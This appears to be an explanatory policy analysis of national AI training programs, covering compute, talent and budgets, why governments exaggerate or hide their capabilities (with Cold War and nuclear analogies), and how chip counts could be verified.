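Retention figures depend heavily on which researchers are counted. Among the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries, 70 percent ended up in China. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and only ten had gone to Chinese ones. The two results are compatible because a list of a Chinese company's authors naturally includes many people who returned to China. To estimate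 how many researchers a country keeps, an analyst should start with everyone working there in a given year and count how many stayed.

Even a few departures can matter, though. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. New arrivals matter too, and the AI Index finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. This decline has a large effect on who could staff an American program in ten years, though little effect on next year's staffing.

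### What holds Europe back

European experts disagree about which input is the binding constraint. Stasenko and Langlais, writing in June 2026 during the temporary US ban on foreign use of Anthropic's best models, think it is know-how. They argue that Europe has already secured public computing power through EuroHPC, its network of shared supercomputers, but that no amount of compute can restore lost skill. They have an interest in this conclusion because skill is what a small lab like theirs has to offer.

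Sieker also doubts that a lack of chips is the main problem, but for a different reason: it is unclear whether anyone would use the EU's planned "gigafactories" of 100,000 chips each. Only a leading AI lab could fill one, and Europe has just one such lab, the French company Mistral, which trained two of the 36 models above 10^25 FLOP. Sieker does list compute among the reasons for Europe's weak position, along with talent and access to data, but is mainly concerned about demand for the new sites.

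Andersson Lipcsey and Negele consider a lack of capital the chief cause, although their RAND study is about distributed training, not finance. More than 100 experts consulted by the EU's AI Office put computing infrastructure and energy first, according to the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026). The panel included developers and investors who might benefit from public spending on chips. OpenEuroLLM (2026), a consortium building an open multilingual model, gives more direct evidence for the experts' view. It met its first-year goals but had trouble securing enough compute for its final models.

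Some of the disagreement about what holds Europe back comes from assuming different training targets. DeepSeek trained V3 with 2.8 million chip-hours, equivalent to running about 1,300 chips for 90 days. Those chips would be around 1 percent of the 123,000 H100e that RAND counts in Europe. Europe has plenty of chips for a model like V3, so the obstacle must be skill, organization or access to the chips. But the site that trained GPT-6 Astra had about 250,000 H100e, twice RAND's total for Europe. RAND's count probably misses many European chips, but most of those have other users. Even an excellent European team would not have enough chips for a run of that size, or enough money to buy them.

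A current project could test the claim about skill. Pokee AI's *Europe Names Its Frontier AI Champion* reports that the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, won the EU's frontier AI competition. The prize is up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. If EuroHPC owned all 123,000 H100e, that share would provide almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. Private companies own many of those chips, but even a third of that compute would be four times what V3 needed. If EUROPA used that much and its model was still worse than V3, a lack of chips could not explain the result, though the requirement to cover 24 languages might partly explain it.

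If Sieker is right, new European clusters will stand partly idle even at market prices, whereas a compute shortage would cause long queues and rejected applications. If capital is the constraint, a European lab that raises several billion euros should soon be able to rent chips, hire experienced people and train a much better model. American experience suggests that money isn't enough. According to an article from VUB, a university in Brussels, Meta, Microsoft and xAI struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, though none of the three is short of money or chips.

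### Better algorithms and borrowed models

A country that wants to match an existing model usually needs less compute than the original developer used, because training methods keep improving. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) cites estimates of 1.8 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 3.0 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later. V3 scored within about ten points of GPT-4o, a stronger successor to GPT-4, so it was probably at least as good as the original GPT-4. The compute needed for that level of ability therefore fell by a factor of 6 to 10 over the period, or roughly 3 to 4 a year.

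One pair of models is thin evidence, but the result is close to a broader estimate. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers found that the compute needed for a given performance in language modeling had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. An analyst can use a factor of 3 as a rough correction:

compute needed after *t* years = original compute ÷ 3^*t*

Training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By July 2027, better methods should cut the compute needed for a model of the same ability ninefold, to about 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which Korea's 10,000 chips could perform in 19 days. But if the frontier keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest run of mid-2027 will use 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take the same chips more than eleven years. A government can count on the ninefold reduction if it promises to match a two-year-old model, but not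 if it promises to lead, because its rivals will have the same methods and more chips.

A follower may also get the discount late, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret. In 2025, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. A follower has to rediscover some of the improvements or hire people who know them.

Starting from an open-weight model saves even more, because the program skips pretraining. The resulting model may serve the country well, but it doesn't show that the country could have trained the original one.

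A program can also train its model through distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a strong "teacher" model. *Dependence Day?*, a paper from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, explains that the student keeps much of the teacher's performance while needing less compute, memory and energy. The AI Index reports that mixing real text with model-written text sometimes speeds up training by a factor of five to ten, but that the final model is no better than one trained on real text alone.

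These methods bring a follower close to the best existing models, but a leader has no better model to copy. The leaders' advantage may even be growing, since the VUB article argues that the best models help their owners build the next ones. A follower also needs continued access to the models it learns from. A government that threatens to build its own model after losing access to American ones can't count on learning from those models, though it can keep using any open weights and outputs it has already downloaded. Applying every discount in full may count some savings twice, because some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from training on other models' outputs.

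### Training on older chips in Brazil and Mexico

Malagon and colleagues asked whether middle-income countries could train a useful model below the frontier if export controls or prices kept them from buying enough new chips. They took V3's training compute, 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, as the target and compared Nvidia's H100 with the older A100 in runs of 90 and 150 days. They then checked whether each plan stayed within three limits for Brazil and Mexico: 50,000 chips, 10 megawatts and $52 million.

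All the plans passed. The H100 plans cost $8 million to $14 million and the A100 plans $20 million to $33 million. Power was not an obstacle because demand peaked at 1.5 megawatts or less, and electricity cost less than $0.4 million. The researchers concluded that export limits were not the bottleneck and that the choice of chip determined the cost.

The chip limit was unlikely to matter for such small runs. It also seems to come from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government rescinded in May 2025, five months before the study appeared, according to The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026).

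The cost estimates are less reliable. Malagon and colleagues assumed 55 percent utilization, the top of the range in Epoch AI's database, and applied it to the H100's 8-bit speed. By their formula, about 350 H100s could finish the run in 90 days, or about 750,000 chip-hours. Training the real V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are equally fast. The table shows the hardware costs recalculated at the study's own prices, using DeepSeek's actual chip-hours for the H100 and a more typical utilization of 33 percent for the A100.

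| Plan | Published cost | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 90 days | $14 million | $56 million |
| H100, 150 days | $8 million | $33 million |
| A100, 90 days | $33 million | $58 million |
| A100, 150 days | $20 million | $35 million |

The H100's advantage almost disappears, because most of it came from assuming that 8-bit training doubles the chip's speed without reducing utilization. Both 90-day plans now exceed the $52 million limit, while both 150-day plans stay within it. This supports the study's other argument, that a government short of good chips should plan for a longer run. Brazil's real costs would be higher still, because the published figures appear to omit its 16 percent import duty on chips. The study mentions the duty, but its costs for the two countries are almost identical.

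Brazil or Mexico could afford the hardware even at $35 million. But that estimate leaves out staff, data and failed runs, and it holds only if a first-time team works about as efficiently as DeepSeek. The main obstacle for either country is therefore more likely to be the team than the chips.

### Reading a budget

Committed money is money that a legislature has approved or a signed contract requires someone to pay. "Mobilized" or "leveraged" money also includes what a government hopes others will add. *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025) explains, for example, that the EU promises to leverage €200 billion through its InvestAI plan, but the public target for large-scale infrastructure is at most €20 billion. An analyst should count committed money first and add private money only as investors sign contracts to provide it. Published totals can also be too low. The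 Next Web (2026) notes that data on private investment probably understate China's spending, because the Chinese government also channels money through state investment funds.

A budget also needs to state the period it covers. Sieker cites an estimate that the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, puts the growth in development costs at a factor of 3.5 a year. At those rates, a sum that pays for one frontier model in 2027 would cover 8 to 17 percent of the cost of one in 2029. A program that promises to keep pace with the frontier therefore needs a budget that grows every year.

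The cost of the final run is only part of the total. Zegart and Johnston (2025) write in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that experts have widely disputed DeepSeek's famous figure of about $6 million for training V3. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, V3's 2.8 million chip-hours come to $5.6 million, so the figure covers little besides the final run. Staff would cost far more. If DeepSeek employed 200 researchers at $100,000 a year each, their pay would total $20 million a year, and experienced researchers can earn many times that salary.

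The cost of experiments and failed runs is harder to estimate because companies rarely publish them. At the three developers that Epoch AI studied, final runs took less than half of the research compute. A budget should therefore allow at least as much for experiments and failures as for the final run, and a new team should probably allow more. If a program buys its chips, this work takes extra time instead of extra money. A cluster that needs 100 days for the final run may need another 100 days or more for the earlier work.

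In Korea's plan, chips and data use up the state's entire 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion). That leaves nothing for electricity, which would cost about $44 million a year for a site drawing 50 megawatts continuously at $100 per megawatt-hour. The separate talent program, worth about $18 million, is enough to pay 180 people $100,000 each for one year. Until the private companies sign for their share, the plan has no money for the people who would use the chips.

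## Why governments exaggerate or understate their programs

A government usually knows more about its chips, money and staff than outsiders do, and it chooses which facts to publish. An analyst who relies on official figures therefore has to ask whom the government was trying to influence, and whether it would have said the same thing if its program were much weaker or stronger.

The question became more pressing in June 2026, when governments learned that they could suddenly lose access to the best American models. On June 12 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't practically enforce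 a nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching Fable 5. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than on chips. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and thought the problem too minor to justify a recall.

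The controls lasted less than three weeks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on July 1. But the EU's cybersecurity agency got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands responded to US export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models by joining calls for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). The European Commission warned that such measures must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In these statements, neither the politicians nor the Commission threatened to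 build a European frontier model if Washington cut off access again, and they gave no model size or date. The Decoder also found European experts divided between building European AI and securing access to American models through contracts and trade policy.

The Commission published its plan on June 3, nine days before the cutoff. The plan aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years and targets €422 billion of total investment in several technologies, according to The Executive Brief's *U.S. cut off Anthropic’s Mythos access Friday*. An analyst can test the plan's promise to build data centers. Any threat to train a frontier model after a second cutoff is, so far, only an inference by commentators.

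### Why states cannot simply tell each other the truth

If a European government did make that threat, others would doubt it. The political scientist James Fearon gave the standard explanation why in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Fearon asked why states go to war when fighting is costly for both sides and there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer. Suppose two states are dividing $100, each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war, and fighting would cost each of them $20. Each can expect $30 from a war (half of $100, minus $20), so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. They can miss such a deal if they disagree about their relative strength. If both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much.

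Rational states disagree in this way when each knows things about its own forces or determination that the other doesn't. They could avoid a war by sharing this private information, but Fearon argued that they don't because each also wants a good deal. A state that seems stronger than it is may win concessions or deter a challenge. One that hides its strength may avoid provoking an attack or keep the advantage of surprise.

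Asking a government how strong it is doesn't help when it would gain by exaggerating. Suppose state A would demand less of state B if B announced that it was ready to fight. Then B would make the announcement whether it was true or not. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand whatever B says. Such an announcement is called cheap talk, a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. As a result, true warnings are discounted along with false ones. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected Russia to bluster, and the warning hardly changed their minds.

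Fearon allowed for exceptions. Cheap talk can carry information in certain kinds of bargaining, and states that deal with each other often enough can build a reputation for honesty.

A government that says it will build its own AI unless it gets access, chips or a treaty has reason to exaggerate its ability to do so. Suppose its own model would be worth $10 billion to the country and cost $8 billion to build, while access to an American model would be worth $12 billion. If the program is feasible, the country can gain $2 billion without a deal, so it won't pay more than $10 billion for access. If the program is infeasible, it would pay up to $12 billion, so it could save up to $2 billion by convincing the supplier that the program is feasible. The supplier knows this and has reason to doubt the threat, even when the country could carry it out.

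### What nuclear threats suggest about AI threats

Governments have made similar threats with nuclear technology for decades. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) describes how South Korea tried to acquire the means to make plutonium in the early 1970s to keep American troops from leaving. Japan used its civil nuclear program to bargain for the return of Okinawa. In the early 1990s, North Korea threatened to make plutonium for weapons unless the United States provided energy aid.

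A threat to build a nuclear weapon works only if the other side believes that the state can build it and will stop if it gets what it wants. The threat is empty if the state has too little capacity, but too much makes the promise to stop hard to believe, because a mature program is difficult to reverse and the state has to do more to prove that its intentions are harmless. Volpe found that states were in the best position when they could produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs. In *Threatening Proliferation*, Volpe (2018) calls this the "Goldilocks zone" and argues that capacity beyond it brings diminishing returns in bargaining. Volpe (2023) points out in *Leveraging Latency* that the threat often fails anyway.

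In AI, the closest equivalent to producing fissile material is probably having a powered site with enough chips for a large training run and a team that has already managed a smaller one. A government that has announced a program but has only 1,000 chips has not reached that point. One that has nearly finished training a frontier model is past it, since nobody would expect it to discard the model. If Volpe's pattern holds for AI, governments with weak programs have a reason to exaggerate them in negotiations, and those with very advanced programs have a reason to understate their progress.

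But AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways. An old bomb design still works, but if the trend continues, a cluster big enough for today's largest training run will provide only a fifth of the computing power needed for next year's, so a state has to keep buying chips to stay in the middle zone. A promise to stop is also harder to check, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers one month and train a model the next. And since American companies supply most of the chips, the US government may be able to block a program without offering anything in return.

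A threat to build AI probably also gives a country that aims below the frontier less leverage than a nuclear threat did, because the other side may have less to fear. A few nuclear bombs can offset a much stronger rival's army. A Korean model about as good as Chinese models that anyone can download would cost American companies some sales, but it would hardly shift the balance of power. The US government might be content to let Nvidia sell Korea the chips.

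### Reasons to understate

A government that fears a preemptive attack has the strongest reason to hide a program. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and argues that there is a significant risk that a state would attack a rival close to developing superintelligent AI. Even if that risk is small, a government that takes it seriously will not publish its chip count. Fearon's example of Japan in 1904 shows why a state may stay quiet even when silence is dangerous. Russian leaders expected to win a war easily, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians because they would not have believed a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

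Secrecy can also work. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. Other governments were suspicious but did not realize how far the program had advanced.

Export controls give governments and companies a reason to understate their programs. A Chinese developer that boasts about what it achieved with Nvidia's chips gives the US government an argument for restricting them, and one that used smuggled chips can't report its full stock without revealing the smuggling. Developers also have a reason to understate the size of a training run if stricter rules apply above a certain size.

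A developer may also want to look efficient, since a cheap model impresses investors and customers. ChinaTalk allowed for such motives in its workload count when it raised DeepSeek's reported chip-hours for V3 by half, from 2.8 million to 4.2 million.

The motives are real, but the size of the correction is a guess, and a basic check supports the reported figure. If V3's 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP took the reported 2.8 million chip-hours, the chips ran at about 30 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, which is ordinary. The corrected figure of 4.2 million implies a speed of only 20 percent, which would be poor for such a skilled team. The check isn't fully independent, because the number of training tokens also comes from DeepSeek. Still, the reported figure is probably about right for the final run, which is nearly all it covers. Removing the correction would change the national total little, lowering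 ChinaTalk's workload estimate for China from 2.8 million H100e to 2.6 million.

### Voters and vendors

At home, incentives mostly favor exaggeration. A minister gets credit for a large number on the day of the announcement, while any shortfall may appear only after the next election. This is one reason budgets include "mobilized" private money that nobody has committed. Ministries and companies competing for the same funds also benefit if the program sounds decisive for the country's future.

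Chip vendors benefit too. News that one country will buy hundreds of thousands of chips encourages its neighbors to order their own, and the vendor loses little if the country later buys fewer. Nvidia and Korea's science minister both gained from the headline about 260,000 chips, so their agreement on the figure adds little to its credibility. Data center builders have similar motives, which may explain Nscale's early claim about the power at its Loughton site.

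Domestic audiences can also make a government more careful about what it promises. Fearon counts the political damage from a broken promise among the things that make a statement risky for a government. That damage depends on whether voters will notice the failure while the same people are in office. A promise to deliver a named model by next year is therefore more informative than a promise to lead the world by 2035.

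### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He meant intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 of them in service sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). By February 1960 the agencies had cut their mid-1961 projection to 140–200 launchers.

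The American agencies shared their evidence but disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a secret memorandum, lists their 1960 projections: 50 from the Army and Navy, 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large American missile program, gave the highest number.

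All of the earlier estimates were too high. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, in a document included in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. Even that was somewhat high, according to the CIA. The estimate fell because the agencies had better coverage of the ground. Analysts had positively identified launch complexes for the first time, and they found that many suspected areas contained none. They had also learned that launch sites at the Soviet test range closely resembled those in the field, so they knew what to look for. The Air Force dissented and still put the number at about 50.

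Khrushchev's boasting contributed to the error, but the analysts' own reasoning mattered more. They knew from test flights that the missile worked, assumed that Soviet leaders would want many of them, and attributed the lack of evidence for large deployments to Soviet secrecy. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a smaller type, even though a large deployment may have been feasible.

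Sputnik made it easier to overestimate how many rockets the Soviet Union had. The satellite was genuine and expensive, and launching it required a powerful rocket. But it showed only that Soviet engineers could build such a rocket, not that factories were producing hundreds. An impressive AI model similarly shows that a team can train models but reveals little about how many chips the country has.

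### Iraq's ambiguity about its weapons

Iraq made the opposite claim, denying that it had weapons others believed it was hiding. The Soviet Union had supplied Iraq with 819 Scud-B missiles. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its longer-range missiles and its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. In 1995 Iraq admitted it had concealed some Scud-type missiles, but said it had destroyed them on its own by late 1991. UN inspectors could not verify this and became warier of everything else Iraq told them. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons.

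After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for 16 months. The group's *Regime Strategic Intent* states that Iraq's capability to make weapons of mass destruction had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", and the group found no evidence that any Scud-type missiles remained after that year. Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild the capability once UN sanctions ended, but had no written plan for doing so.

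To end the sanctions, Saddam Hussein had to convince the United Nations that his weapons of mass destruction were gone. But he regarded Iran as his main enemy and didn't want to look defenseless. Inspectors concluded that he kept his position deliberately ambiguous, mainly to deter Iran, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Until late 2002, many senior Iraqi officers were unsure whether the weapons existed. American analysts had few sources inside Iraq and lacked what the inspectors' leader, Charles Duelfer, called "ground truth", according to PBS.

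Iraq's denial that it still had banned weapons was largely true, but its earlier lies made the denial unconvincing, and it had removed the best evidence by destroying its missiles without witnesses. A government that gives up a secret AI program could have the same problem if it scatters or destroys the chips before anyone has counted them. Governments may also be addressing several audiences, such as voters who want a world-class model and a supplier that might cut off the chips. An analyst who finds different figures in different speeches should first check the audience for each speech.

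### How much a statement should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an announcement should change an analyst's estimate. Suppose an analyst has checked a country's chips, power, money and staff and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it can train the model it has announced. Suppose also that 90 percent of capable states and 70 percent of incapable ones would make such an announcement. Out of 100 states like this one, 18 of the 20 capable states and 56 of the 80 incapable ones would announce a program. Only 18 of those 74 states are capable, so the announcement raises the probability from 20 to just 24 percent.

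A costly signal is an act that a state without the capability or intent would find too expensive to perform. Suppose 20 out of 100 states are capable, and 60 percent of the capable states would send a certain costly signal, but only 5 percent of the incapable ones would. Then 12 capable and 4 incapable states send it, so the probability that a sender is capable is 12 out of 16, or 75 percent.

The result depends heavily on the share of incapable states that could send the signal. If that share were 20 percent instead of 5, the probability would rise only to 43 percent. So the analyst should spend more effort on how a weak program could fake the signal than on how impressive it looks.

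If a state has had time to send the costly signal and hasn't, the probability falls from 20 percent to about 10 percent, unless the state is trying to hide its program.

When ten ministers make the same announcement, they are probably repeating one decision, so their statements together are little more evidence than a single statement. Treating each one as new evidence can mislead an analyst, because it raises the probability to about 75 percent, as high as with the costly signal.

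### Signals that cost something

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, divides costly signals in AI into four types. Its examples mostly concern responsible behavior, such as commitments to test models or account for chip use, but the same types can help show whether a training program is real. This table gives examples of each type for a national program.

| Type | When the government pays | Example |
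|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it backs down | A public deadline before the next election |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Nonrefundable payments for transformers or turbines |
| Installment costs | In the future, over several years | A ten-year contract to buy power for the site |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money later | Chips that it can rent out |

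A high price alone doesn't make a signal informative. A rich state can buy 10,000 chips as easily without an experienced team as with one, so the purchase is good evidence of money but weak evidence of skill. It is also weaker evidence of intent than spending on equipment that only the program's site can use, because the state could rent out the chips if it changed its mind.

The team's last model is again the best evidence of skill, particularly if the team has published the weights and a detailed technical report. But an inexperienced team could fine-tune a foreign open-weight model and present the result as its own, so an analyst should compare the model's design and parameters with those of existing models.

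Some acts look costly, but a state with no serious program could do them at almost no extra cost. A memorandum of understanding usually commits neither side to buy anything. A groundbreaking ceremony costs little compared with a data center, and a large contract that is easy to cancel guarantees little of its headline value. A government can also announce, as if it were new, a supercomputer it had already ordered for weather forecasting or university research.

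CSET also warns that companies lead much of the work in AI and may have different aims from their governments. If a Korean company buys chips for its cloud business, the purchase shows that the company expects customers, but the government may have had no part in it. The chips still add to the country's capacity, so they belong in an estimate of what the state could do, even if they aren't evidence of its intentions.

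### When revealing capabilities makes a race safer

Accurate information can make a technology race more dangerous, even though outsiders usually want governments to reveal more. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) analyzes this with a mathematical model of two states competing to build a powerful and risky technology.

Each state in the model starts with a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows it down:

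performance = capability − safety

The state with the higher performance is more likely to win. The winner then uses the technology, which succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both states. A state gets 1 if it wins and succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and a value in between if its rival succeeds. Enmity is how much a state loses when its rival succeeds.

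The model's results depend on decisiveness, which measures how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.5 has a 62 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 95 percent chance when it is 6. In most cases, more decisive races are more dangerous, because each state gains more by cutting corners.

Revealing both states' capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the states are. If they learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from taking risks and the leader has room to be careful. If they learn that they are close, both cut back on safety. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity between the states, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows full safety,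 but a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.11 and an 89 percent chance of disaster. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

These numbers illustrate how the incentives work and don't predict real risks. The model treats capabilities as fixed, so a state that learns it is behind can't respond by doubling its budget. It also assumes that public information is true, which leaves out the bluffing Fearon described.

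Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that, in the case of the missile gap, Soviet leaders hoped the United States would give up if it believed it was far behind. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 ICBMs to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. The researchers attribute this reaction to the secrecy of the real Soviet numbers. But the US Air Force was convinced that the gap was large, and in their model, a state with that belief competes less when capabilities are public. A simpler explanation is that the United States was rich enough to catch up, a possibility the model doesn't allow.

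Openness looks fairly safe for a country in Korea's position. Even with its planned chips, it would be far behind the leading American developers, and revealing that is unlikely to make them cut corners. The safety of openness is harder to judge for the United States and China, because it depends on how close they are and how much a small lead in AI is worth, and nobody can measure either very well.

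## What verification of compute adds to the estimate

A government that wants others to believe its figures can let them check those figures. Verification means collecting evidence about a state's chips without relying on the state's own claims. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) states that self-reporting by developers is no replacement for outside oversight.

Arms control specialists divide verification into two questions, which *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies to AI. The first is completeness, or whether the state has declared all the chips that could train a model, and the second is correctness, or whether it uses the declared chips as it says. Suppose a government declares one site and says its 10,000 chips serve a public chatbot. If those chips are training a military model, the declaration is incorrect. If another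 30,000 chips are running elsewhere in the country, it is incomplete, even if everything the government said about the first site is true. An inspector at the declared site could discover the military model but not the other 30,000 chips.

For an announced program, the analyst mainly wants to confirm that the promised chips exist, and one visit may be enough. If the analyst instead suspects a secret program, they need an upper limit on what the state could be hiding, which requires accounting for all of the state's chips.

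### What each tool can show

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by purpose. Some measures address correctness by keeping declared sites within the rules. Others address completeness by tracking new chips as they leave the factory or looking for existing undeclared chips. The proposals concentrate on declared sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first, because a small site looks like an ordinary building.

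Production records are the best starting point for checking that a count of chips is complete, because so few companies can make advanced chips. The United Nations estimates that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) predicts that even classified government programs will have obtained their chips through traceable channels.

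Outsiders mostly have sales estimates with wide margins of error. For smuggling into China alone, Epoch AI's 90% interval is 1.3 million H100e wide. Governments can get better figures where chips have to pass through a checkpoint. The United States requires H200s sold to China to go through an American testing laboratory first, so that it can charge a 25% tariff, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). That should give Washington a good count of legal exports, but the chips are much harder to audit once they are in China.

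Seven of the eight proposals also call for a registry of where every chip is. Keeping it accurate requires checking that the chips haven't moved. In a location check, servers in known places send a chip a signal and time its reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away, given the speed of signals in optical fiber. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on these replies.

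The US Congress is considering a requirement of this kind, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defense bill. An industry association that includes Nvidia called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately said the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act would accept inspections or company attestations instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the version a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" audits rather than surprise ones, and gives the government up to a year to issue the requirement. Under the wording Rehman quotes, the rule would apply to exports and transfers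 of chips, so it would probably exclude most chips already installed abroad.

Inspections need no new technology, and Scher and Thiergart believe they could begin immediately if the host agreed. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure no chips were removed. To check correctness as well, they would need to know what the chips had been doing. One approach is to keep a log of every job, rerun a sample of the jobs to check the log, and calculate how much chip time remains unexplained. A site with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors can confirm 900,000 of them, the other 100,000 are equivalent to 1,000 chips running the whole time.

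Rerunning jobs to verify them requires a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code, and none exists yet. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that verifying what data centers do appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

Satellites can detect data centers without the host's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten consider them reliable for detecting sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100e, which need unusually large cooling equipment. This threshold comes from a single study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better than this classifier.

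Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal things that sensors can't, such as what a team is training and why. Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well and note that they have strong precedents. Rocco reports in *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act* that in May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill that would reward and protect people who report chip smuggling. Little is public about what intelligence agencies can already do. IFP recommends that American agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute, so it evidently considers the present ones inadequate.

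| Tool | Question it helps answer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales estimates | Completeness | In use, with wide margins |
| Records from factory to site, chip registry | Completeness | Proposed |
| Location checks | Completeness | Proposed, with a US bill pending |
| Counting chips at declared sites | Completeness, in part | Possible now with the host's consent |
| Running declared jobs again | Correctness | Needs further research and a trusted data center |
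| Satellite images | Completeness | In use for large sites |
| Grid data | Completeness | Utilities find other hidden loads this way |
| Power meters at declared sites | Correctness | Tested on simulated data and single chips |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Both | In use, with a US reward program pending |

A state that tries to hide its chips can weaken most of these signals. Koopmanschap and Barten think even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could then go unnoticed, though the largest would be hard to hide.

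### The accounting rule

The tools work best in combination, because a count of declared chips only becomes informative when the analyst subtracts it from the total:

undeclared chips ≤ total supply − verified chips − retired chips

Total supply is every chip the country has ever bought, made or smuggled in. Verified chips are those that inspectors have counted, and retired chips are those known to have been scrapped or sent abroad. The analyst should list separately any chips that the state rents in other countries.

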